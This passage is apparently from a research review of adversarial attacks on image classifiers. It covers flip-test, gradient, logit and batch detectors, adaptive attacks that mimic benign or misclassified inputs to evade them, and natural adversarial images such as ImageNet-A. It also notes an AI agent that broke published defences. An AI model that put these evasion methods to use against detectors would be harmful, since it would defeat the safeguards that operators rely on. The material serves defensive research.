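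The researchers published histograms of $D$ comparing crafted errors with natural ones, but no AUROC for that comparison. The histograms cover 5,000 ImageNet images and a targeted attack. Crafted errors mostly had high scores, while the scores of natural errors overlapped more with those of correct predictions. The researchers called the separation between the two kinds of error "fairly good".

The two published AUROCs don't determine how well the flip test separates crafted errors from natural ones, since they would also fit a case in which most natural errors scored higher than crafted ones. The histograms rule that case out. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width after suitable rescaling, the AUROC for crafted against natural errors would be about 0.8. On that rough estimate, the flip test distinguishes crafted errors from natural ones about as well as it distinguishes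 natural errors from correct predictions.

A likely reason is that an attack fits its pixel changes to one orientation of the picture, so they lose much of their effect when the picture is mirrored. The classifier then often returns to the true class, which makes $D$ large. A natural error usually comes from the content of the picture, and a dog that looks like a wolf still looks like one when mirrored. If this is right, attacks that start from hard pictures should be harder to distinguish from natural errors, because the classifier has no confident correct answer to return to.

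Bahat and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew everything about the detector. This attacker treated the classifier and detector as a single classifier with an extra class, "flagged", and searched for an image that it would assign to a chosen wrong class. The detector's threshold allowed 1% false alarms. The result depended heavily on the softmax temperature $T$, a number that divides the logits before the classifier turns them into probabilities. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between logits. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give a top probability of 84% at $T=1$ but above 99.99% at $T=0.15$. At low temperatures, the detector's comparison depends almost entirely on the few leading classes, which are harder for the attacker to control.

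| Transformation | Temperature | Attacks that evaded the detector | Average size of change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Zoom | 1 | 97% | 1.71 |
| Mirror | 1 | 100% | 1.64 |
| Half-pixel shift | 1 | 93% | 1.20 |
| Zoom | 0.16 | 55% | 6.84 |
| Mirror | 0.12 | 53% | 7.54 |
| Half-pixel shift | 0.15 | 84% | 4.17 |

The sizes of the changes are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The oblivious attacker evaded the mirror test 2% of the time, with an average change of 0.75. At the ordinary temperature, the adaptive attacker nearly always succeeded with invisible changes. At a low temperature, about half of its attacks on the mirror and zoom tests failed, and the successful ones made visible changes.

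This protection applies to targeted attacks, but an untargeted attacker with knowledge of the detector needed an average change of only 1.4, which people would not easily notice. Bahat and colleagues considered untargeted attacks less interesting on ImageNet because it has many nearly identical classes, such as similar breeds of dog. These attacks matter more for error camouflage, because classifiers also confuse similar breeds when there is no attacker.

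### Wrong labels that look ordinary

A defender might try to recognise an attack by the label the model gives the image, since a dog labelled "truck" is more suspicious than one labelled as the wrong breed. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined the labels of 289,244 adversarial images made from 19,025 photographs that seven networks all labelled correctly. Each adversarial image was transferable, meaning it also fooled a network other than the one used to create it.

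In 71.1% of cases, the wrong label was among the five classes the fooled network had ranked highest for the original photograph. Of the attacked images of dogs and their relatives, 84.6% were labeled as another class in that group. The group contains 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so a random wrong label would fall within it about 13% of the time. For cats, which have 13 classes, 51.3% of the attacked images were labeled as another cat class, compared with about 1% expected by chance.

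The label alone therefore often gives a defender little evidence of an attack, even though the attackers did not try to choose a plausible one. Ozbulak and colleagues asked whether such results should count as successful attacks or as plausible misclassifications, but they did not compare the results with the networks' natural errors. The photographs were easy enough for seven networks to agree on, so any confusion over them would be unusual. One of the two attacks could change each pixel value by up to 38/255, nearly five times the common limit of 8/255. A detector that examined the picture might detect a change of that size even if the label looked ordinary.

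### Natural errors with the gradients of attacks

The best evidence that the two kinds of error can look alike comes from *AdvCheck*. Its detector uses the local gradient, the rate at which the network's confidence in its chosen class changes with the outputs of one internal layer:

$$\mu_i(x) = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial \varphi_i(x)}$$

Here $y^c$ is the confidence and $\varphi_i(x)$ is the output of layer $i$. The values for adversarial images were up to a thousand times as large as those for correctly labelled images. The researchers needed only 10 ordinary images, and 200 images that the network misclassified after random noise was added, to build a detector for a CIFAR-10 network. The detector caught at least 98% of the images from each of eight attacks.

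It also flagged up to 97% of the misclassified training images and simulated-weather images described earlier, compared with an average of about 70% for five older detectors. An attack detector with the higher rate would raise false alarms on nearly all natural errors, though the researchers present that rate as an advantage.

The older detectors were supposed to find attacks, yet they flagged an average of 70% of the natural errors. Two of them had flagged only about 1% of benign images in the main test on the same network. Even if the other three flagged every natural error, these two must have flagged at least roughly a quarter on average, so their false-alarm rate was much higher on natural errors than on benign images overall. However, this evidence comes from a single network and from training images that it still misclassified after learning from them, which may be unusual or badly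 labelled.

When an adaptive attacker tried to keep the local gradient close to that of the original image, the detector still caught between 82% and 96% of the attacks, depending on the network and on how strongly the attacker favoured concealment. The rate was lowest at the strongest emphasis on concealment that the researchers tried, so an attacker who emphasised it more might evade detection more often. An attacker who only wants to pass for a natural error has less to conceal, because the gradients of crafted and natural errors already overlap.

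The overlap in *AdvCheck* and the separation in the flip test can both be real, because the two methods measure different things. The local gradient measures how sensitive the network's answer is to small changes in the image. Small-change attacks leave an image close to the boundary between two classes, and natural errors also tend to be closer to a boundary than correct predictions, which *RAT* (2025) uses to detect them. The flip test checks whether the cause of the error remains when the image is mirrored. A defender could use the gradient to find likely errors and then the flip test to separate crafted errors from natural ones.

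The scale of the gradients may also make natural and crafted errors look more alike than they are. A twofold difference between them would be hard to see next to a thousandfold gap between correct and wrong predictions. The detector was not trained to detect such a difference either, since its training data contained only correct predictions and errors caused by noise.

### The same errors under different detectors

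A newer study shows how much the choice of measurement matters. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, ran several detectors on the same natural errors and the same four attacks. Their own detector, MACS, estimates which classes each layer of the network favours and checks whether the pattern is typical of the label that the network finally gives. They set every detector's threshold to pass 95% of correct predictions on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Their miss rates for one network, a vision transformer with 87% accuracy, imply that the detectors flagged these shares of each group:

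| Detector | Natural errors | BIM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MACS | 45% | 49% | 47% | 70% | 77% |
| Highest probability | 43% | 31% | 29% | 70% | 70% |
| Feature squeezing | 25% | 63% | 52% | 84% | 57% |

The BIM and PGD attacks take many small steps and drive the network to high confidence in the wrong label. The Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool attacks, as set up here, made the wrong class only slightly more likely than the right one.

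MACS flagged natural errors about as often as the BIM and PGD images, so a flag gives a defender almost no help in telling them apart. Feature squeezing, which works much like the flip test but smooths the image instead of reflecting it, flagged the PGD images twice as often as the natural errors. Its flag rates for Carlini–Wagner images and natural errors differ by 59 percentage points, so the total variation distance between those two groups is at least about 0.59.

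The confidence detector flagged natural errors less often than attacks that stopped just past the decision boundary, but more often than high-confidence attacks. An attacker who can adjust the strength of an attack could probably choose a level at which the detector flags crafted and natural errors equally often. Capelli and colleagues tested only attacks that were not designed to evade the detectors, and all of them started from images that the network had labelled correctly.

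### When natural errors behave like attacks

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, worked out when tests of this type can help. Their detector applies six mild changes to an image, such as blurring it or rotating it by two degrees, and scores how stable the label and the confidence remain. A label can flip only if another class overtakes the leading one. If $\gamma$ is the gap between the two highest logits and $\Delta$ is the list of changes in the logits, a flip requires

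$$\gamma \leq \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

With logits of 4, 2 and 1, the gap between the top two is 2. The shortest change that makes them equal lowers the 4 by 1 and raises the 2 by 1, and its length is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

The classifier's normal output already shows the gap, so a stability test adds information only if the logits of wrong predictions move further than those of correct predictions with the same gap. On clean images, the logits of natural errors hardly moved any further. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the movement separated natural errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515. Across 14 CIFAR-10 networks, the stability score was slightly worse at detecting natural errors than the highest probability (0.904 against 0.920).

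On attacked images, the order reversed. When PGD could change each pixel by up to 2/255, the stability score separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. At 8/255, the figures were 0.73 and 0.02. An AUROC of 0.02 means that attacked images nearly always received higher confidence than clean ones, so a simple detector that flagged unusually high confidence would have scored about 0.98. It would probably separate attacked images from natural errors at least as well, because natural errors usually have lower confidence than correct predictions. An attack this strong therefore looks very little like a natural error.

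Kalita and Singh also tried an adaptive attack that rewarded both a wrong label and a stable one. They tested it on four networks with changes of up to 4/255. As they increased the weight on stability in two steps, the share of attacks that fooled the network fell from 98% to 70% and then to 6%, and the detection AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.67 and then to 0.09. The AUROC of 0.09 is weak evidence against the detector because almost all of those attacks failed to change the label. The middle weight is more useful to an attacker. With changes of up to 8/255, it fooled the networks 86% of the time and still reduced the AUROC to 0.67.

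Kalita and Singh got different results for natural errors when they tested the networks on noisy images instead of clean ones. Across four kinds of noise, the stability score detected these errors better than the gap between the logits did, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Blurring alone worked best, with an AUROC of 0.878 against 0.753 for the logit gap. Blurring removes some of the noise, so a label that depended on the noise changes. The networks were also overconfident on these images, with an average confidence 38 percentage points above their accuracy.

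Like strong attacks, these natural errors have unjustified confidence and a label that changes when the image is smoothed. A detector that distinguishes attacks from ordinary mistakes on clean photographs may therefore fail on noisy ones. Kalita and Singh did not directly compare these errors with attacks, but a related experiment suggests the same problem. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.8 to 0.9 in many settings, but as noise increased, the internal features of benign and adversarial inputs overlapped more and detection approached chance.

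### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to have trained a detector to tell crafted errors from natural ones and then tested it against an adaptive attacker. The closest studies do only part of this.

Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, noted that existing error detectors could not separate natural errors from adversarial inputs, and that doing so would help people fix the right problem. Their detector, RED, learns to predict the gap between a network's confidence and a target score, which is 1 if the network's label is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the network is 90% confident and RED estimates that this is 40 points too high, the corrected score is 50%. RED also estimates its own uncertainty, which they proposed using to diagnose where an error came from. However, they trained RED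 on correct predictions and natural errors, with no crafted errors.

*VoteAlign* trains its detector, in part, to rank attacks above normal images that already score high. Many of those images may be natural errors, but the training selects them by score, whether or not the classifier got them wrong.

Even a good detector may catch some natural errors less reliably than others. *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that every method it tested performed much worse on two collections of difficult natural photographs. An attacker could exploit this by selecting inputs without altering them.

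The adaptive attackers in the flip test and *AdvCheck* also had a harder task than error camouflage requires, because they tried to make crafted errors score like correct predictions. If a defender must let most natural errors through, the attacker only has to make crafted errors score like natural ones, whose scores in the flip test lie between those of correct predictions and those of ordinary attacks. The published evasion rates may therefore understate how easily an attacker could evade such a defender.

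## Experiments in which attacks imitate what detectors measure

An attacker who knows what a detector measures can shape an input so that the measurement looks harmless. Researchers have tried this on more than twenty detectors since 2017 and usually succeeded. Their attacks imitated benign images, nearly all of which the classifier labels correctly, rather than the classifier's natural errors. The two kinds of imitation differ in difficulty and are useful against different defenders.

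### Ten detectors in four families

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose any. Using MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, they measured how much more an attacker had to change an image to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier.

| Family | Detectors | What they examine | Result against an adaptive attacker |
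|---|---:|---|---|
| Second classifier | 3 | Whatever a network has learned to notice in attacked images | Changes about 10% larger on digits and up to 34% larger on photographs |
| Principal components | 3 | Variation in directions that ordinary images rarely use | No gain over an ordinary network |
| Distribution | 2 | Whether an image, or a set of images, resembles ordinary ones | One detector made changes 86% larger on digits; neither worked on photographs |
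| Blurring or randomness | 2 | Whether the label survives a blurred image or a randomly altered network | No gain from blurring; randomness made changes 80% larger on digits and about five times as large on photographs |

Six of the ten detectors were less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker didn't know about them. One detector, which uses the output of the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images from simple attacks. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, it caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. A test that compares whole sets of images failed to detect a set of 10,000 attacked photographs.

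The adaptive attacker defeated all ten detectors. On digits, the two most effective detectors forced the attacker to make changes that people could begin to notice. On photographs, the changes stayed invisible, even where they had to be five times as large.

A difference that seems intrinsic to attacks can be a product of the dataset. One detector relied on attacked digits varying in directions in which ordinary digits almost never vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the picture, where the pixels of an MNIST digit are nearly always exactly zero and a typical attack makes them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such blank border. Even on MNIST, an attacker could avoid the difference by leaving the border unchanged.

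The density detector of Feinman and colleagues had a similar weakness. It relies on attacked images lying far from the training images of their new class. But on CIFAR-10, 80% of attacked images scored as more typical of the wrong class than the original images did of the right class.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that there were "no known intrinsic properties that differentiate adversarial examples from regular images". Their experiments show that researchers had repeatedly mistaken features of particular attacks for properties of all attacks, although ten failures can't prove that no distinguishing property exists. The experiments also show that one failed attack is weak evidence that a detector works. The detector that uses randomness caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed against it, but the second attack fooled it 98% of the time.

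### Copying the logits of benign images

In 2019, Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed a detector that adds random noise to an image and measures how the logits change. Noise tends to undo an attack, so the logit of the true class rises relative to the logit of the wrong class. They reported that the detector caught 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%.

In *Are Odds Really Odd?*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) gave attacked images the logits of benign ones. For each class, they averaged the logits of the benign images that the network assigned to it, both with and without noise. They then altered other images, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, until their logits were close to those averages. They called this Logit Mimicry. They also built a stronger detector, a small neural network that reads the same logits, and retrained it on the new attacks. These are the shares of attacks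 that each detector caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, with the same noise level throughout:

| Detector | Standard attack | Logit Mimicry | New attack on this detector |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original test | 99.9% | 2.2% | – |
| Network reading the logits | 100% | 1.6% | – |
| Network retrained on Logit Mimicry | – | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Network retrained for 25 rounds | – | 83.1% | 2.9% |

The original test flagged the disguised attacks less often than it flagged benign images, probably because benign images scatter around the average for their class, while the attack aimed for that average. Being too typical can be a clue, which may be how the retrained network caught 62.7% of the attacks. The clue disappeared once the attacker took the retrained network into account.

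Hosseini's group concluded that no detector can rely on logits. That claim is too broad, because they tested only one network and one image dataset. Still, 25 rounds of training would have been enough to reveal a stable difference if the detector had been able to learn one.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, independently broke the same detector with inputs made to match the logits of a single benign image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these inputs, and it caught none when the attack also accounted for the noise.

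Tramèr and colleagues explained why the detector had seemed so effective. Standard attacks produce images that are either unusually close to a decision boundary, where noise easily flips the label, or classified with unusually high confidence. Benign images mostly lie between these extremes, and an adaptive attacker can aim for the same region. The detector was one of 13 defences that they at least partly broke, although nearly all the designers had run their own adaptive tests.

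### Copying a whole set of images

An attack that disguises each image can still be detected from a group of images. For example, if every attacked image has a confidence of exactly 80%, no single image looks unusual, but a hundred together do, because confidence varies among benign images.

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, designed an attack against detectors that compare sets of images. Their main target was SAMMD, which compares the network's internal responses to a suspect set with its responses to benign images. With 30 to 50 images per set, SAMMD detected three standard attacks every time. Even when each adversarial image copied the features of one benign image, much as Tramèr's group had done with logits, tests at most of the network's layers flagged more than 60% of sets of 100 images.

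Kaya and colleagues instead altered 250 images together, so that as a group they resembled a random set of benign images with the same labels. When they matched only one layer of the network, detectors at other layers still flagged 80% to 100% of the sets. When they matched all the layers, 97% of the images fooled the classifier, and no layer's detector flagged more than 3% of sets of 100 images. These detectors flag up to 5% of benign sets by design.

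The same images also evaded four detectors that judge one image at a time. When set to catch 95% of a standard attack, these detectors had false-alarm rates of 40%, 34%, 56% and 83%. When set to catch 95% of the disguised attack, their rates were 95%, 92%, 88% and 90%; random guessing would give 95%. The researchers counted five published detectors as defeated, these four and SAMMD, although the fourth had performed poorly even on the standard attack.

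SAMMD could still detect the disguised attacks in large sets. Given 2,000 attacked images, half for tuning and half for testing, it flagged 78% of the sets with 4% false alarms. Kaya's group found that no set detector performed acceptably with fewer than about 1,000 attacked images. Small differences add up over many samples, as they do for a campaign monitor, but few defenders could collect 1,000 attacked images without benign ones mixed in.

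### What the disguise costs

Attacks that succeed in a laboratory may be impractical outside it, partly because they can require larger changes to the image. Kaya's attack had to be allowed to change each pixel value by up to 0.03, compared with 0.02 for a standard attack with a similar success rate. It was also harder to conceal when it fooled the classifier more often. A version that fooled the classifier 58% of the time almost never triggered the SAMMD detector, while one that always fooled the classifier triggered SAMMD on 20% of sets of 300. The flip test of Bahat and colleagues also forced a targeted attacker to make visible changes, but only at low softmax temperatures.

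Lack of knowledge hinders the attacker more. Kaya and colleagues prepared attacks on one network and used them on another of the same design. Success fell from 97% to 46%, and the best layer's detector flagged 84% of sets of 100 inputs instead of 3%. Carlini and Wagner's results suggest that keeping the classifier secret matters more than keeping the detector secret. Against a digit classifier with no detector, attacks prepared on a substitute needed an average change of 5.1, compared with 2.05 when the attacker had the classifier itself. Adding one of the detectors, with its parameters also secret, raised the average for substitute-based attacks only to 5.3.

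Some attacks need a lot of computation. One of the 13 defences made the network's output jump erratically as the image changed, and the attack that broke it evaluated the network about two million times per image. An attacker with a copy of the network can do this in private, but one who had to send that many queries to the defender's system would be easy to notice.

Combining tests doesn't always help. Roth's detector caught 17% of the logit-copying attacks, but only 10% when it combined ten kinds of noise, because each test had to flag fewer images to keep the total number of false alarms the same. Another of the 13 defences paired two tests that seem to conflict. The first required an image to keep its label under noise, which rules out images too close to a decision boundary. The second required the image to be easy to turn into an adversarial example, which rules out images too far from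 a boundary. Tramèr's group often found attacked images that passed both.

It is harder to find a change that fools both a classifier and a detector than one that fools the classifier alone. An attack can use up its allowed change making the detector more certain that the image is harmless, while the classifier still gives the right label. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) designed an attack that avoids this problem and used it on four detectors that nobody had yet broken. The classifiers' accuracy fell to 0%, and the detectors' AUROCs fell below 0.5. The designers of one of the four had planted weaknesses in the classifier to attract attacks, which would then leave a recognisable trace. They had reported that 2% of attacks succeeded, but the new attack succeeded every time within the same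 limit on the change.

The remaining obstacle for attackers is the need for skilled labour. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. Kaya's attack weakened that argument two years later by working on several detectors without adjustment. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) then used an AI agent to do the whole job, and it broke 18 of 24 defences written as exercises but only 9 of 51 in researchers' original code. Coding agents have improved greatly since, so the need for skilled labour probably protects defenders less now.

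### Two detectors from 2026

Designers are now more likely to attack their own detectors. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one network to another, includes such attacks in its final evaluation. Two other papers from 2026 report results in enough detail to compare with the older work.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, trained a second network, the verifier, on adaptive attacks, which targeted both it and the classifier. The verifier works directly from the image, and the detector flags the classifier's label if the verifier gives that label too little probability. With changes of up to 8/255, between 51% and 57% of adaptive attacks evaded detection on three image datasets. Four older kinds of detector, which rely on the classifier's confidence or internal features, missed 97% to 100%. The improvement came from training on adaptive attacks. Without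 that training, 99.8% evaded detection in one test.

The verifier is still far from reliable, catching only 22% to 29% of those attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far limited the Euclidean size of the change instead of the largest change to any pixel value, about 95% of attacks got through on two of the collections and 38% on the third. The verifier had not been trained on such attacks, and on CIFAR-10 the new limit allowed a total change about 1.7 times as large. Its training attacks also imitated the inner features of their target class, but this didn't help it detect attacks. On CIFAR-10, a verifier trained without the imitation let through 51% of attacks, compared with 57% for the verifier trained with it.

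Partial success of this kind is plausible because Tramèr's reduction rules out only detectors much stronger than the best classifiers. It also has a precedent in the 2020 study, where the defence that held up best, a set of detectors trained on attacks, fell from 55% robust accuracy to 37%. The researchers doubted that a better attack could reduce it much further.

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) again tests batches of images. Its detector measures how widely the network's features spread across a batch and how much they shift when noise is added. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it flagged 82% of 10-image batches from an attacker who knew both measurements, and nearly all 20-image batches. Used separately, the two measurements caught 19% and 39% of the 10-image batches, so combining them clearly helped here.

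This is much better than SAMMD did against Kaya's attack, but the attacker in Zhou and colleagues' experiment could change each pixel value by only 4/255. That is about half of what Kaya's attack used, and it makes an attack harder to disguise. Attacks are also harder to detect when mixed with other people's images. The detector flagged 90% of 50-image batches when 40% of the images came from an oblivious attacker, but only 35% of batches when 20% did. Harmless changes in the images can also trigger the detector.

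### Imitating errors instead of correct predictions

These methods could probably imitate natural errors with little modification. Kaya's attack imitates whatever images the attacker supplies. In one test, it altered photographs of Boeing 747s to resemble those of Boeing 737s, and a detector that had always noticed the switch between aircraft no longer did. An attacker could supply the classifier's mistakes instead, but none of these studies tried this. Hosseini's group included some mistakes by accident, because they averaged over all benign images that the network gave a particular label, whether or not the label was correct. The network was 92.7% accurate, so errors made up about 7% of those images.

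Imitating natural errors is a poor way to evade an error detector. In the study by Capelli and colleagues, the confidence detector would flag 43% of perfect imitations of natural errors, compared with 5% of perfect imitations of correct predictions.

Attackers who directly target a model's uncertainty estimates usually have a reason to make errors look correct. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) calls this an overconfidence attack. An underconfidence attack instead makes every prediction look unreliable, so that operators start to ignore the system. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) combined the two without changing any predicted labels. Its attack reversed error camouflage by making natural errors look like correct predictions. It raised the network's confidence in those errors and lowered its confidence in correct predictions,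 until about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong.

Detectors that test a set of inputs together also give attackers a reason to imitate correct predictions rather than errors. If a classifier errs on 5% of its inputs, a batch of 50 contains 2.5 natural errors on average. Fewer than one batch in a thousand would contain ten errors by chance, so ten attacks that perfectly resembled errors could still make the batch look abnormal.

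If a defender tolerates natural errors, an attacker who imitates one can accept whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. Carlini and Wagner, Hosseini's group and Kaya's group all tested attacks that had to reach a chosen class, and Bryniarski and colleagues estimate that attacks without a chosen class are about ten times easier. Those experiments may therefore overstate the difficulty for an attacker who only wants a plausible mistake. Natural errors may also be easier to imitate than correctly classified inputs on networks hardened by adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues note that giving an image the logits of another class is hard on such networks. Hardened networks also make more natural errors, so the attacker has more to choose from.

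An attack that evades a detector by imitating correct predictions becomes easier to identify once someone discovers that its label was wrong. Suppose an analyst collects a classifier's known errors and looks for attacks among them. Such an attack stands out because the network gave the wrong label with as much confidence as it normally has in a right one. In Kalita and Singh's tests, confidence alone separated natural errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of 0.92. It would separate natural errors equally well from attacks whose confidence exactly matched that of correct predictions.

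An attacker might satisfy both by imitating only the natural errors that the detector already misses. In Capelli's experiment, the detector missed 57% of natural errors. If the attacks matched these missed errors exactly in everything the defender could observe, the confidence detector would pass every attack. The limit $F/w$ would then apply to the analyst, so an analyst willing to suspect 1% of natural errors could catch at most $0.01/0.57$, or about 1.8%, of the attacks.

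## Natural images and natural-looking changes used as attacks

An attacker can find an error that a detector will miss by running ordinary pictures through a copy of the classifier and the detector. They then submit a picture that the classifier mislabels and the detector doesn't flag. The picture is unaltered, so it has no trace of tampering. A detector that looks for classification errors could in principle still flag it, but the attacker has already checked that the detector in use lets it through.

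But an attacker is unlikely to pick such pictures at random from the classifier's usual errors. Most attackers would choose pictures that serve their purpose, from whatever collection they have. Those choices can form a pattern across many pictures even when no single picture is suspicious.

### The test set attack

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) called the simplest version the "test set attack". The attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model will misclassify an image drawn at random from its usual inputs. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable because each made some natural errors.

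If a classifier gets a fraction $e$ of its inputs wrong, an attacker submitting random pictures needs $1/e$ attempts on average to find an error. That is about 200 attempts against the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, but only 16 against the top hardened model on RobustBench. Hardening a model against small changes can therefore make it easier to attack with unmodified images. Gilmer and colleagues cite a calculation that hardening one ImageNet-era model was worthwhile only if attackers using small changes were present at least 7.1% of the time.

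This was part of a wider criticism. More than fifty papers had studied the same game, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey that rule, and found none. They sorted attackers by what they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that nobody can notice | None found |
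| A given input, with any change that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | A disguise worn past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Any input that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
| Any input at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone |

People who watch a pirated boxing match don't mind odd cropping, so the pirate has no reason to hide it. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. But Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a less noticeable attack could go undetected for longer and give the attacker "better deniability", which are also the benefits of error camouflage.

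Their evidence that such attacks are easy came partly from *Not Hotdog*, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. Users with no apparent expertise had posted pictures that fooled it, including one of a granola bar and one of a traffic cone. In a more formal test, the researchers drew a line at a random angle across handwritten digits. The strongest hardened digit classifier of the time typically gave a wrong answer within six tries, although it had withstood every attack limited to the small changes it was trained to resist.

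Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of it. He argued that the number of possible errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. By his standard, a formula that reliably produces an error is dangerous even if such inputs almost never occur by chance. Unaltered pictures are a serious threat only if their errors carry over from one model to another.

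### Pictures chosen because a model misread them

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, tested this. They built a collection called ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs on public websites, using ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to select them:

1. They chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, leaving out near-identical ones, so that any confusion would be a glaring mistake.
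2. They downloaded pictures of each class and deleted any that either of two ResNet-50 networks labelled correctly, even from just one of ten crops.
3. They deleted pictures for which either network gave the true class more than 15% confidence.
4. They limited each confusion, such as a Persian cat labelled "lynx", to 15 pictures.
5. They checked the rest by eye and kept clear pictures of a single class.

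The researchers started with 81,413 dragonfly pictures. Automatic filtering left 1,452, about one in 56, and they kept 80 of those, though they could have chosen hundreds more. The finished collection has 7,500 pictures.

The errors carried over almost completely to other networks of the time. DenseNet-121, which was not used to select the pictures, labelled about 2% of them correctly, roughly 90 percentage points below its accuracy on ordinary pictures of the same classes. Other networks without special additions scored between 1.3% and 9.4%, so an attacker who had selected pictures on one network could have fooled another at least nine times out of ten. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that attackers could copy known errors instead of calculating pixel changes. Adversarial training raised one network's score on ImageNet-A only from 1.3% to 2.7% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures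 from 89% to 82%.

Many of the mistakes had recognisable causes. A network labelled a candle "jack-o'-lantern" with 99.94% confidence, although there was no pumpkin in the picture. A black and white dragonfly was labelled "skunk". Some backgrounds also misled the networks, which had learned to associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. An attacker who understands these causes can stage a photograph that triggers a mistake instead of searching for an existing one.

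A second collection, ImageNet-O, contains 2,000 unaltered pictures of things outside ResNet-50's 1,000 classes, which the network still labelled with high confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether low confidence could distinguish these pictures from ordinary ones. On a measure where guessing scores about 17% and perfect separation 100%, the networks they tested scored between 16% and 21%. A detector that relies on low confidence would therefore have been almost useless on this collection.

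However, neither collection is a representative sample of natural errors. The selection removed confusions between similar classes, which are common, and limited the number of examples of other frequent confusions. Although the pictures are natural, a defender who compared a large batch from ImageNet-A with the classifier's usual mistakes would probably notice too many bizarre labels.

### What remains of the effect in newer models

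The best models now classify most of these pictures correctly. *Perception Encoder* and *DINOv3* report scores for several image models. In a zero-shot test, the model matches each picture to written class names without training on labelled ImageNet pictures. In a probe test, researchers train a simple final layer on ImageNet and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

| Model | Test | Ordinary ImageNet | ImageNet-A |
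|---|---|---:|---:|
| Perception Encoder, largest | Zero-shot | 85.4% | 92.6% |
| SigLIP 2, largest | Zero-shot | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| Perception Encoder, smallest | Zero-shot | 78.4% | 62.4% |
| SigLIP 2, smallest | Zero-shot | 78.2% | 55.0% |
| DINOv3 | Probe | 88.4% | 86.9% |
| Franca | Probe | 84.8% | 56.5% |

The zero-shot figures come from *Perception Encoder* (2025) and the probe figures from *DINOv3* (2025). The largest models do better on ImageNet-A than on ordinary ImageNet partly because ImageNet-A leaves out the near-identical classes. Some ImageNet-A pictures may also have been in the models' training data, since they all came from public websites.

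Small models still do much worse on ImageNet-A. The smallest Perception Encoder is only seven points behind the largest on ordinary pictures but thirty points behind on this set. A model's accuracy on ordinary pictures is therefore a poor guide to how many of the older models' errors it still makes.

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared 22 models and found the same spread. It put human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%, close to the best models' scores. SigLIP 2 did best overall. But versions of CLIP, an older and widely used model that matches images with captions, scored only 34% after training to resist small pixel changes, worse than ordinary CLIP. As in 2019, resistance to altered images did not carry over to unaltered ones.

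A high score on ImageNet-A shows that a newer model shares few of ResNet-50's errors, but the model may still make many errors of its own. Even at 92.6% accuracy, the largest Perception Encoder misclassifies about 555 of the 7,500 pictures. An attacker could find more by repeating the selection with a current model as the filter, keeping only the pictures that model gets wrong. How well those pictures would fool other current models is an open question.

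The newest general-purpose models still make natural errors on harder visual tasks. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested them on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as jigsaws and paper folding. On puzzles that differed from the benchmark's training examples, GPT-6 Astra answered 80.6% correctly, Gemini 4 Argon 73.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 48.7%. These scores measure puzzle solving rather than object recognition, but an attacker would still have many wrong answers to choose from.

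Attackers can also generate pictures instead of searching for them. Jia and colleagues used an image generator to make animal pictures from descriptions such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A search program kept adjusting the descriptions to cause more errors. CLIP labelled only 38% of the resulting pictures correctly, although each contained a recognisable animal.

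### Three kinds of resemblance

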